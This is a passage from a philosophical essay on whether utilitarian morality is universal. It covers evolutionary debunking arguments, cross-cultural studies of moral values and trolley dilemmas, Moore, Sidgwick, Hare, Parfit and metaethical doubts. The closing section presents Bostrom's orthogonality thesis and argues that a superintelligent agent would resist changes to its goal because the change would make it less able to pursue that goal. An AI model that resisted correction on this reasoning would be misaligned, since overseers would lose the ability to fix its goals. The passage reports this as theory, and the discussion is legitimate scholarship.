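- Whether a killing is close-up and physical makes no moral difference.
- Our objection to pushing therefore responds to something irrelevant, and we should give it no weight.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that this argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience. The second step is a moral claim, which no brain scan could establish. Someone who accepts it can reach the conclusion just by noticing how the two cases differ. This claim also rests on an intuition about what matters morally, so the argument can only use one intuition to challenge another and can't show that intuitions in general are worthless.

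Greene accepts that science alone can't produce a moral conclusion, but argues that it can show what our judgments respond to, which we may not know. If a study showed that juries treated black defendants more harshly, we would need the premise that race is irrelevant to guilt to conclude that the juries were wrong, but the study would still be useful. In a 2009 experiment that Greene led, about twice as many people approved of using a distant switch to drop the stranger through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him, and few people would want to defend that difference.

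This is a good reply to the charge that the facts make no difference. But Berker is still partly right, because the useful evidence comes from asking people about carefully varied cases and not from scanning their brains. In the same experiment, physical force mattered only when the victim was a means of saving the others. The intuition therefore seems to depend partly on whether we are using someone, which followers of Kant consider highly relevant. A difficult case for them is one in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that only the body of the person on it stops the trolley from reaching the five. Most people still approve of diverting the trolley in this case.

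Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to only a few of the cases that pose problems for the definition. Ted could break his promise to Ed without touching anyone. The surgeon could kill her patient by changing the settings on his drip from another room, and most people would presumably object just as strongly.

### Whether impartial concern survives

A broader argument from evolution covers more of these cases. Natural selection favours parents who put their own children first, whether or not they have a moral reason to. It may also favour people who return favours and keep their word, since others will want to cooperate with them. If so, we would expect people to think that Ana should save her own baby and that Ted should help Ed, even if both judgments were false.

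The same reasoning threatens the definition. Natural selection also favours creatures that hate pain, because pain usually accompanies injury. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, we should stop trusting our belief that suffering is bad. A hedonist would then have no reason to think that what she wants to maximise has any value.

In a 2012 article, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer propose that we can trust an intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers agree, and if there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track the truth. Their main example is Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Evolution should have discouraged this belief, since people who made sacrifices for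 distant strangers would tend to leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we accept it because we can reason, an ability that also lets us do advanced mathematics that never helped our ancestors survive. The intuition that we should favour ourselves or our families fails their third condition, because evolution plausibly explains it.

Guy Kahane, who also led the work on the Oxford scale, answered in 2014 that this argument defeats itself. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad, and impartial concern for everyone's good has no content unless we know what is good. Any defence of the conviction about suffering may also work for a parent's partiality.

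Hedonists often say that anyone in agony knows directly that her pain is bad, however she acquired the capacity to feel pain. This is more convincing than the parent's claim to know directly that her child matters more, because the badness seems to be part of the pain itself. But it establishes at most that the pain is bad for the person feeling it. She still needs the impartial principle to conclude that she has a reason to prevent everyone else's pain.

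It may also be possible to explain why people accept that principle without assuming it is true. People who support impartial rules may find it easier to win others' trust, and concern for one's own group could have spread to everyone as groups traded and merged. These explanations are speculative, but so is much of the evolutionary case against partiality. Even if the principle withstands this objection, it does not imply that we should add up welfare, maximise its expected value or reject constraints.

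### Intuitions inside the formula

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog post *Whose Utilitarianism?* raises a related doubt. He had hoped utilitarianism would be more objective than his own intuitions. But a utilitarian first has to decide which of people's conflicting desires count, how to combine them, and how to avoid results such as the repugnant conclusion. Alexander thought that with enough ingenuity he could build a version that matched all his intuitions. That version would have no authority independent of them, and someone with different intuitions could build another.

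In Alexander's main example, you wake in a distant future in which everyone spends their time stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. They have used genetic engineering to remove all their other desires, and can no longer appreciate art, science or love. You could build them a better pleasure machine or reverse the engineering. Alexander thought utilitarianism clearly favoured the machine, but he clearly favoured reversing the engineering. He concluded that he had followed utilitarianism only because he usually liked other people getting what they wanted.

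The expected-welfare definition favours the machine if hedonism or a desire theory of welfare is true. If an objective list theory is true, the definition could favour reversing the engineering. A defender could keep both the definition and Alexander's intuition by choosing a theory of welfare that fits the intuition. But this supports his point, since the intuition would then be the reason for choosing that theory. One of his readers added that utilitarians also rely on intuition to decide which beings count.

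Alexander's tentative solution is an imaginary contract. Suppose Alice builds abortion clinics and burns down churches, while Bob builds churches and burns down clinics. Both would gain from agreeing to stop the burning. Even if a billion people can't negotiate such an agreement, each could work out what it would contain and act on it. However, this kind of morality covers only people who already agree about enough. Alexander would offer no contract to the people with the pleasure machines, because he would rather remake their society than compromise with it.

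Another reader compared a moral theory to a curve fitted to data. We use our intuitions about easy cases to construct the theory, test it on other easy cases, and then rely on it in hard ones. A theory with an exception for every intuition would fit them all but predict nothing about new cases. On this view, the definition's simplicity counts in its favour, and every adjustment made to avoid a bad result weakens that advantage. This seems a better model than treating either the formula or the intuitions as beyond correction, although it doesn't settle how much weight to give simplicity.

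### The case for systematic principles

In his essay "Future-proof ethics", Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues from history for trusting principles over case-by-case judgments. People who followed their intuitions and the norms of their time have endorsed terrible things, including lynching. Karnofsky wants an ethical system that will still look good after further moral progress. He suggests applying a few basic principles consistently, giving priority to the greatest good, and counting any being that can feel pleasure or suffer.

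Utilitarians have an impressive record on some questions. Kahane and colleagues note that they were among the earliest supporters of legalising homosexuality, which Bentham defended in 1785. But we may remember these utilitarians because their side won. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and utilitarian, wrote a book attacking Mill's views on liberty and the equality of women.

Critics also object that the essay assumes what it needs to prove. We see moral progress in history because moral views have moved closer to our own. A devout Christian from 1400 would see decline in the same history. When Karnofsky appeals to the horror of lynching, he relies on an intuition about a particular kind of case, without first calculating lynching's effects on total welfare.

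Part of this objection can be answered, because some moral change depends on factual knowledge that we have good reason to think has improved. We no longer burn people as witches because we know that there are no witches, and we have stopped caring for the welfare of ghosts for the same reason. These examples don't show that later generations are better judges of what matters once the facts are clear.

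A systematic morality can also be wrong. Catholic moral teaching is a body of principles that its followers apply even when the results feel wrong to them, and someone in 1400 could have called it future-proof. Applying principles consistently can expose a prejudice, because a person has to explain why she treats similar cases differently, but it can also mean applying a mistaken premise to every case. Karnofsky uses utilitarianism mainly for questions such as where to donate, and keeps separate rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

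## How far moral judgments agree across cultures

Psychologists have studied moral intuitions mainly in rich Western countries, so agreement among their participants may reflect only a shared culture. Any claim of universal agreement needs evidence from a much wider range of societies. Researchers have looked for this evidence in anthropologists' written accounts, in interviews in small communities and in online experiments.

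### Seven values in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory they call morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve problems that arise when people could all gain by working together or by settling disputes without a fight. They predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

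The study covered 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies. Each had at least 1,200 pages of description, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from these texts, and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of the 962 observations, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs indicated that the Chuuk also value property.

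The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A paragraph counted as approving if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", so an ethnographer's choice of words could be enough to count as approval. The records also have many gaps. Curry and colleagues found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and they tended to find more where the archive held more text. They reasonably infer that fuller records would reveal more of the values, but nobody has such records. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases built from ethnographies have systematically missing information and unrepresentative samples.

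Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies in the same archive. They listed words and phrases connected with each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs. They then used the paragraphs that people had already coded to estimate which societies held each value:

| Value | 60 societies, coded by people | Same 60, estimated from word counts | All 256, estimated from word counts |
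|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The word counts are a crude measure. Human coders found family values in 138 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. The program found them in 579, but only 110 of those were among the coders' 138. A word like "clan" can appear in a paragraph about families that contains no moral judgment. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by about as much in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there should be close to those for the first 60. They may be right, but this inference relies on the first 60 societies, so the larger study adds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

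They also found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Another reported that Pashtun children are encouraged to steal because successful theft shows self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between the seven values, in which courage, for example, outweighs property. The theory allows for this because it predicts that people will condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation. But if every exception can count as a conflict between values, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this worry in a comment published with the 2019 paper.

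### Values that favour some people over others

Even if all seven values are universal, most of them favour some people over others. Curry and colleagues' instructions to their coders listed siding with one's family in a dispute, avenging a relative's death, giving members of one's group preferential treatment and going to war to defend the group. Respect for property included not stealing, "from your group at least". The expected-welfare definition, by contrast, counts a stranger's loss as much as a cousin's.

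Suppose ten villagers raid their neighbours. Each villager gains 2 units of welfare, and the neighbours lose 50 in total. The villagers have been loyal, brave and cooperative, but total welfare has fallen by 30.

A utilitarian can still want people to have such values, since partiality often does good. But that doesn't show that people who have them are trying to maximise total welfare, and some of their norms seem to reduce it. In another comment, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that could benefit both sides and save lives. Curry and colleagues reply that they expect moral rules to misfire sometimes, especially when people face new problems such as organ transplants. They agree that ordinary morality works more like a set of conditional rules than an open-ended calculation of consequences.

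However, the study didn't measure impartial concern, so it can't show that such concern is rare. The coders found plenty of praise for generosity, but they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all, so they left generosity out. Harm was not one of the seven categories either. Curry and colleagues think that people condemn harm when it undermines cooperation and approve of it when it supports cooperation, as punishment can. Bloom objects that if you punched someone in the face in any community in the world, you would have a lot to explain. The omission of harm matters because a concern with limiting it is the widely shared value that best fits the definition of morality as maximising welfare.

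Surveys of how people treat strangers provide more direct evidence about impartiality. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) used representative samples totalling 64,000 people from 60 countries. As they explain in a VoxEU column, participants decided how to divide money between strangers and members of their own groups. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported large differences in impartiality both within and between countries, and attributed them almost entirely to people's moral views about how to act in different relationships. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer Kassem and Duchene criticise how such surveys distinguish in-groups from out-groups, though they allow that better instructions might not have changed the results.

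Impartial concern may also depend on how people make a living. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist values were more prominent in groups that used money and traded with other communities. If trade helps to spread impartiality, some societies have had much more reason than others to develop the definition's equal concern for everyone.

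### Accidents and excuses

Under this definition, the morality of an act depends on the information the agent had, so poisoning a well by an unforeseeable accident is very different from doing it on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, asked 322 people in ten societies about cases like this. Eight of the societies were traditional and small-scale, including hunter-gatherers and herders. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

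Participants heard short stories in which a character hit someone, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the character acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

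Across all ten societies, the odds of an act being judged one point more harshly on a five-point scale were about 5 times as high when it was intentional. They were about 20 times as high for theft, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in the two Western communities. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji.

With only about 32 participants from each society, the study could have missed a small effect. The stories were brief and imaginary, and had to make sense in very different languages and ways of life. Anthropologists have reported norms in the Pacific against speculating about other people's reasons, which may have influenced the answers on Yasawa. But participants in every society, including Yasawa, were more lenient towards someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone to reach a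 bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a lot in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa.

The bucket story supports the definition, because people everywhere seem willing to excuse a small harm that prevents a larger one. The results for intent support it less, since some people apparently condemn an accident as harshly as a crime. A utilitarian could reply that blame has consequences too, and that in a village without courts or detectives, holding people responsible for results may do more good than trying to work out what they intended. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that norms about intentions may have become more elaborate in large societies, where third parties settle disputes using evidence. If so, the same standard could lead to different practices in different circumstances, but the study was not designed to test this.

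### Trolley cases in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to three trolley cases on a website available in ten languages. On average across countries, 81 per cent would divert the trolley from five people towards one. This fell to 72 per cent in a version where the side track loops back, and to 51 per cent when saving the five meant pushing a large man off a bridge. Support for the three actions ranked in the same order in all 42 countries.

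The participants were far from typical of their countries. They had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas. Among the roughly 20,000 who gave personal details, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. This may help explain why so many approved of pushing. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that younger generations find such sacrifices more acceptable.

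Countries differed in how often people accepted the sacrifices, and acceptance was lower where it is hard to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of such a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, and that this hurts people more when they can't easily find new friends. Their data can't show whether this is the cause.

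Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested whether the results of Greene's 2009 experiment on physical force also held in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. The effect of physical force appeared in all three groups. In the Eastern and Southern groups, Bago and colleagues could not confirm that this effect depends on whether the victim is a means of saving the others, because the result varied with which participants they excluded. They also found no strong link between participants' individualism or collectivism and their answers.

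All these studies rely on artificial dilemmas, and people's answers depend on what they are asked. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese people how likely they would be to sacrifice one person to save five, and how many people out of 100 would find their choice morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. Both also rated their own willingness to make the sacrifice lower than they estimated its acceptability to others.

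The definition gives the same answer in all three of the cases that Awad and colleagues used. People in 42 countries distinguished between the cases and ranked them in the same order, which suggests that people in all of these countries care about something other than total welfare. The definition therefore describes the judgments people share across cultures as poorly as it describes those on which they differ.

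### The same values in a different order

Societies can agree about which things matter and still disagree about what to do when they conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the wider group in some of the societies they studied and after it in others. Some treated revenge as an overwhelming duty, while others cared more about keeping the peace. Their method recorded only whether a value was present, so they could not measure these differences. People who share all seven values could rank them in 5,040 different orders.

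Such disagreements also occur within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the same paper, notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. Both valued family and justice but ranked them differently.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, 2025) reports a survey of 90 societies. Much of the difference in their everyday norms was explained by how much priority people give to concerns about individuals, such as harm and fairness, over keeping the group together and maintaining social order. Compared with twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

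The distinction between content and priority matters because the expected-welfare definition is largely about priority. It specifies exactly how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Evidence that every society values kindness, or even everyone's welfare to some extent, would not show that people accept that weighting.

### From shared judgments to a correct standard

In a 2018 essay for TVOL, an online magazine about evolution, Curry concluded from the 60 societies that there is a common core of universal moral principles, and that everyone agrees on promoting the common good. Some writers on medical ethics similarly appeal to a "common morality". *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* describes the values of this common morality as so widely shared that they form a stable social compact, and suggests that evolution may have built some of them into us.

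A shared core gives people from different cultures somewhere to start when they disagree. But "the common good" can mean the good of those who are cooperating or the good of everyone affected, and the ethnographies support the first meaning much better than the second. The definition counts the welfare of everyone affected in full, including hens and future generations, who can't return favours or join an alliance.

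Wong draws a more pluralist conclusion, doubting that any framework justifies a single correct answer to every serious conflict between values. The differences in how much weight people give to intentions, relationships and consequences count strongly against any single formula as a description of human morality, because its weights would have to vary between societies to fit the data. But Wong's doubt is about which answers are justified, and these differences don't show that all the weightings are equally good.

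Widespread agreement can't settle this either. Curry and colleagues noticed that nearly all the societies they studied respected property, but that these societies varied in what people could own, and some allowed people to own other people. A slave owner and an abolitionist could have agreed that theft is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence when it has a common cause. Evolution may have made people everywhere favour their relatives, for example, in which case sixty societies that approve of doing so would not be sixty independent pieces of evidence.

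The same point applies to unpopular views. Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who think kinship has no special moral weight, and asked whether their view was a problem for the theory. Curry and colleagues called such views "outliers" and suggested that new moralities like these may fail because they do not sustain cooperation. Such a failure would be a practical problem for utilitarians and, by their own standard, a reason not to promote the view too bluntly, but it would not show that they are wrong about kinship.

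Moral disagreement isn't decisive either. People once disagreed about what causes malaria, but there was still a correct answer. Some moral disagreements also depend on factual ones, as disagreement about burning witches depended partly on whether people believed in witchcraft. Disagreement about the trolley cases is harder to explain this way because everyone reads the same description, although some people may doubt that pushing a man would really stop a trolley. When careful people accept the same facts and still disagree, that is a reason to be less confident about the answer, but it doesn't establish relativism, the view that moral standards hold only relative to a society or a person.

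Most people don't seem to judge as relativists would. In one story used by Barrett and colleagues, a man hits a weak person because he sincerely believes that toughening him up is praiseworthy. His community disagrees, and participants in none of the ten societies treated his belief as an excuse. They evidently thought their standard applied to him even though he didn't accept it, but their agreement doesn't make that true.

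## Whether one morality binds every rational agent

Suppose Dan calculates that taking Ana across tonight would produce more expected total welfare than anything else he could do. He agrees with the result but goes back to bed. He acts wrongly by the expected-welfare definition, and if that definition is universally valid, he does so even if he has never accepted it. Dan might reply that he knows taking her would maximise welfare, but still ask whether it is right.

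### Moore's open question

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, argued that people can sensibly ask a question like Dan's about any definition of "good". His argument goes roughly like this:

- Suppose "good" means the same as some other expression, such as "pleasant".
- Then anyone who asks whether something pleasant is good must be confused about the word.
- But the question isn't confused, and neither is the matching question about any other definition.
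- So "good" doesn't mean the same as any of these expressions.

Moore concluded that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define. His reasoning became known as the open question argument, and it works just as well for "right" and "ought".

*The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, which contains this argument, applies it to Bentham. Bentham held that the greatest happiness of everyone concerned is the right end of human action, but he sometimes seems to have used "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". If so, his principle would be true by definition and would give nobody a reason to pursue the general happiness. It might still be correct as a moral claim, but Bentham would need another argument for it.

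Moore himself made a similar mistake when he first defined "one ought to do x" as "x will produce the most good possible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the open question argument also counts against this definition. Moore gave it up and defended the same principle as a substantive claim, which he thought self-evident.

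The most influential objection to the argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "Water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Rightness could likewise be the property of maximising expected welfare, even though Dan's question makes sense. Derek Parfit replied that the concept of water, unlike the concept of goodness, already has a gap for chemists to fill, because it is the concept of whatever underlies the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers.

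Even if Parfit is wrong about this, a defender of the expected-welfare definition needs a reason to identify rightness with maximising welfare and not with, say, keeping one's promises, just as chemists had evidence that water is H₂O.

### Someone who understands and doesn't care

Suppose Dan accepts that he ought to get up but has no inclination to. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgments but is completely unmoved by them an amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a long dispute about whether such a person is possible.

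Internalists think a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings at least some motivation, except perhaps in people who are irrational or depressed. They would say that Dan doesn't really believe he ought to get up, or that by "ought" he only means what other people call an obligation. Externalists think moral judgments motivate people only together with something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be moral, which Dan may lack.

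The philosopher Adina Roskies argued that some people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion, are real amoralists. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their conclusions, and they lack the usual changes in skin conductance in response to emotionally charged material. Critics reply that these patients may not fully grasp moral concepts, or may be motivated to act on their conclusions after all.

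Neither answer settles whether Dan has a reason to get up. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if his existing desires and concerns could motivate him to do it. If he was right, and none of Dan's desires or concerns could motivate him to help Ana, then staying in bed can be wrong by the definition even though Dan has no reason to get up. Parfit thought we all have a reason to want to avoid agony, whatever we desire. To show that morality binds Dan in the stronger sense of giving him a reason to help Ana whatever he desires, a philosopher would have to show that his indifference is a mistake.

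### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Henry Sidgwick thought that careful reflection reveals a few self-evident moral principles. The argument for impartial concern that Sidgwick gives in *Methods of Ethics* has these main steps:

- If an act is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between them or their circumstances besides their being two people.
- A person's good on the whole is made up of what is good at each moment of her life, and no moment matters less merely because it comes later.
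- Universal good is made up in the same way of the good of all sentient beings. From "the point of view of the Universe", one being's good matters no more than another's.
- A rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at one part of it.

Everyone must therefore give another person's good as much weight as her own, unless that good is smaller, or she is less sure of it or less able to bring it about. Classical utilitarianism adds that pleasure is the only ultimate good, which Sidgwick treats as a separate claim.

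The third step already treats good as a quantity made up of parts. An egalitarian could agree that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's and still deny that we should add up everyone's good. Sidgwick also concedes that the argument establishes only one axiom and doesn't show that it overrides all others. Someone who thinks promises bind us in their own right could accept that axiom too.

An egoist can reject the fourth step by saying that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him, without claiming that it has any special importance to the universe. Sidgwick could not see how to prove him wrong, since the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental. Sidgwick even thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. In his view, morality could be completely rational only if duty and self-interest coincided.

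His best reply was to ask why an egoist should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. If the self is only a series of experiences, as Hume believed, caring about the later ones also needs a justification. But this doesn't make Dan care about Ana, because he could conclude that he has no reason to care about his future either.

In *Hedonism*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asks what it could mean to call something the ultimate rational end "for himself". He thinks that if Dan's happiness is good, it is simply good, and everyone has a reason to promote it. A defender of the expected-welfare definition can't easily use this reply, because welfare is what is good for someone. If "good for someone" makes sense, the egoist can use it to state his view.

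In *The point of view of the universe*, Bernard Williams (2009) makes a different objection, arguing that such impartiality separates the justification of a person's acts from the dispositions that make her who she is. He also made this objection to Hare's two levels of moral thinking.

### Hare's universal prescriptions

R. M. Hare wanted to reach utilitarianism without relying on intuitions, which he thought led to relativism. The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* sums up his claim: anyone who uses moral concepts consistently, in full awareness of the facts, must end up a utilitarian. In one of his examples, I want to move your bicycle so that I can park my car:

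- If I sincerely judge that I ought to move it, I prescribe moving it, much as if I were giving myself an order.
- Moral judgments apply to all exactly similar cases. I must therefore also prescribe moving the bicycle in an imaginary case where I am its owner and have your preferences.
- To know fully what being in your position would be like, I must now want the bicycle to stay put in that case, as strongly as you want it to stay put in this one.
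- I therefore have to weigh your preference as if it were mine, and choose the prescription that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall.

Some critics reject the third step, because I may know exactly how you feel without forming any new desire. Others question the fourth step. I want to move the bicycle in the actual case and leave it alone in the imaginary one, and both wishes could come true, so there seems to be no need to weigh one against the other. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*.

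Hare can answer that I must prescribe the same thing for both cases, so I can't have both wishes. But this requirement doesn't determine how I should choose between them. Suppose one person wants the bicycle moved with strength 10, and three people each want it left alone with strength 4. Adding up the preferences favours leaving it, by 12 to 10. A rule to avoid the largest single disappointment favours moving it. I could prescribe either rule for everyone, whichever person I turned out to be.

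A moral theory can therefore be universal in form without adding up people's welfare. Kant's is universal, but it apparently forbids lying even to spare Ana a night of anguish. To reach a sum of welfare, Hare has to assume that we should weigh different people's preferences against each other as one person weighs her own, much as Harsanyi's impartial observer does.

Hare also accepted that an amoralist can escape the argument by making no moral judgments. If Dan never says anyone ought to do anything, he has nothing to universalise.

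### Parfit's single mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theory agree, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. His argument from Kant to consequentialism, slightly simplified, is:

- Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
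- Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, which gives each of us a strong impartial reason to choose them.
- Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh this impartial one.
- There are no significantly different principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.
- So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

Parfit argued that these are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which brings in Scanlon's contractualism.

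Critics often reject the third step. Suppose the best principles would let Ana's baby drown so that two other children could live. Parfit thought a person could rationally accept even a very large loss for the sake of others, though she could also rationally refuse. But if Ana's reasons to refuse are decisive, not everyone can rationally choose those principles, and the argument fails.

The theories also agree only after Parfit has revised them. Scanlon originally allowed people to object to a principle only on their own behalf, which prevents many small complaints from adding up to outweigh a large one. Parfit thought Scanlon should drop this restriction. A contractualist who keeps the restriction has no reason to think that her theory agrees with the others.

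Even if Parfit's argument succeeded completely, it would not establish the expected-welfare definition. His conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism, and the best rules for everyone to accept would probably forbid the surgeon from killing her patient. The "best" rules also need not be the ones that produce the highest total welfare.

### Doubts about independent moral truths

None of these arguments proves that Dan's indifference is a mistake, and some philosophers think nothing could. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make ordinary moral judgments are claiming to describe objective values, which would have to motivate anyone who knew about them, whatever that person wanted. A good end would need to have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Mackie thought nothing like this exists, so he concluded that moral judgments are false, a view called error theory. An error theorist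 can agree that sailing would maximise expected welfare but deny that this puts Dan under any obligation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that believers in moral facts need not accept Mackie's description of them. They can say a person may recognise a moral fact but fail to act on it because he is weak-willed or irrational. This makes moral facts less strange, but the defender of universal validity still has to explain how a fact could give Dan a reason that doesn't depend on anything he cares about.

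Relativism, which Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz defend, fits the variation in moral codes but has trouble explaining disagreement. Moore noted that if "this is wrong" only reports the speaker's disapproval, two people who seem to disagree can both be telling the truth. If it reports a society's disapproval, a reformer who calls her society's accepted practices wrong must be mistaken. Relativism also doesn't imply tolerance, since a rule against interfering with other cultures would itself be a universal standard.

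A universal morality could still allow some disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bernard Gert was not a relativist but thought that some disputes about how to rank harms, or about whom morality protects, have no single right answer. The expected-welfare definition allows less disagreement, because everyone with the same options and information should get the same result.

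In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to challenge the idea that moral truths are independent of what anyone values. Evolution has strongly influenced our values, so someone who believes in independent moral truths must say how that influence is related to them. If it is unrelated, any match between our values and the truths would be a remarkable coincidence. If our ancestors evolved to recognise the truths, doing so must have helped them to survive. But there is a simpler explanation of our values, since natural selection would favour parental love, for example, whether or not it matched any moral truth.

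Sidgwick set aside questions about the origin of moral beliefs because no theory had claimed to show that the causes of his axioms tended to make them false. Street's argument requires only that the causes had nothing to do with the truth. Some utilitarians, including de Lazari-Radek and Singer, reply that we reach impartial principles by reasoning. Others identify goodness with something natural, such as pleasant experience, and evolution can easily explain why animals value that. But they still have to defend this identification, and if they appeal to how plausible it seems, Street can ask why we should trust that impression.

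### Morality as something agents construct

Street is a constructivist. Constructivists think that moral truths exist but depend on what agents value, or on what they would agree to or conclude under certain conditions. On Street's version, a person's reasons follow from their own values and the facts. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wanted above all to torture people, would have most reason to do so.

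Followers of Kant hope to avoid this result. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing everyone else's. Critics reject the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, much as the egoist refuses to move from his own good to the good of all. Even if the step works, it supports respecting each person, but not necessarily maximising their total welfare.

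A more practical version of constructivism treats morality as a proxy, a set of habits and rules that help agents with limited reasoning power to act in the interests of their society. People construct these rules but can't choose them arbitrarily, just as engineers can't choose any design they like if they want a bridge to stand. This view explains why very different societies might all forbid theft, but not why a society should give weight to outsiders' interests. The villagers who raided their neighbours may have served their own society well. Someone who extends "society" to every sentient being gets much closer to the expected-welfare definition, but she needs a further argument for that extension.

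### Whether very different minds would agree

Humans share an evolutionary history, so even if all of us agreed on one morality, other rational agents might not. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could use this skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

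Against this, someone could argue that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough:

- An agent that can feel good and bad has an incentive to form accurate beliefs and act on them.
- In time it learns how bad suffering can be, and that others can suffer too.
- Suppose you could press a button to prevent your own future agony. You would press it because you know what agony is like, even though you feel fine now.
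- Suppose the button would instead spare a stranger, and you would feel no guilt if you left it alone. You would probably still press it, and apparently for the same reason.
- Any conscious agent with enough knowledge would therefore try to prevent suffering, whoever it belonged to.

"Morally" has a weak sense here. Such an agent would give other beings' experiences fairly impartial weight and avoid obvious atrocities, but it would not have to maximise total welfare.

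The main disagreement is about whether knowledge can motivate an agent by itself. Hume thought that beliefs never lead to action without a desire. On his view, you press the button for the stranger because you already want strangers not to suffer. Removing guilt from the story doesn't remove that desire, and an agent who lacked the desire could know everything you know and not press the button. Hume's opponents think that some beliefs about what is right or good can motivate people directly or produce new desires. The argument for moral convergence depends on a stronger premise, that knowledge of suffering motivates every conscious agent strongly enough to outweigh its other desires.

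Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire for something else, or be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. The only clear conflict between the two sides is over an agent that is conscious, fully understands suffering and still wants paperclips above all. The convergence argument implies that such an agent would eventually change its goal. Bostrom gives a reason to expect the opposite. The agent would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change.

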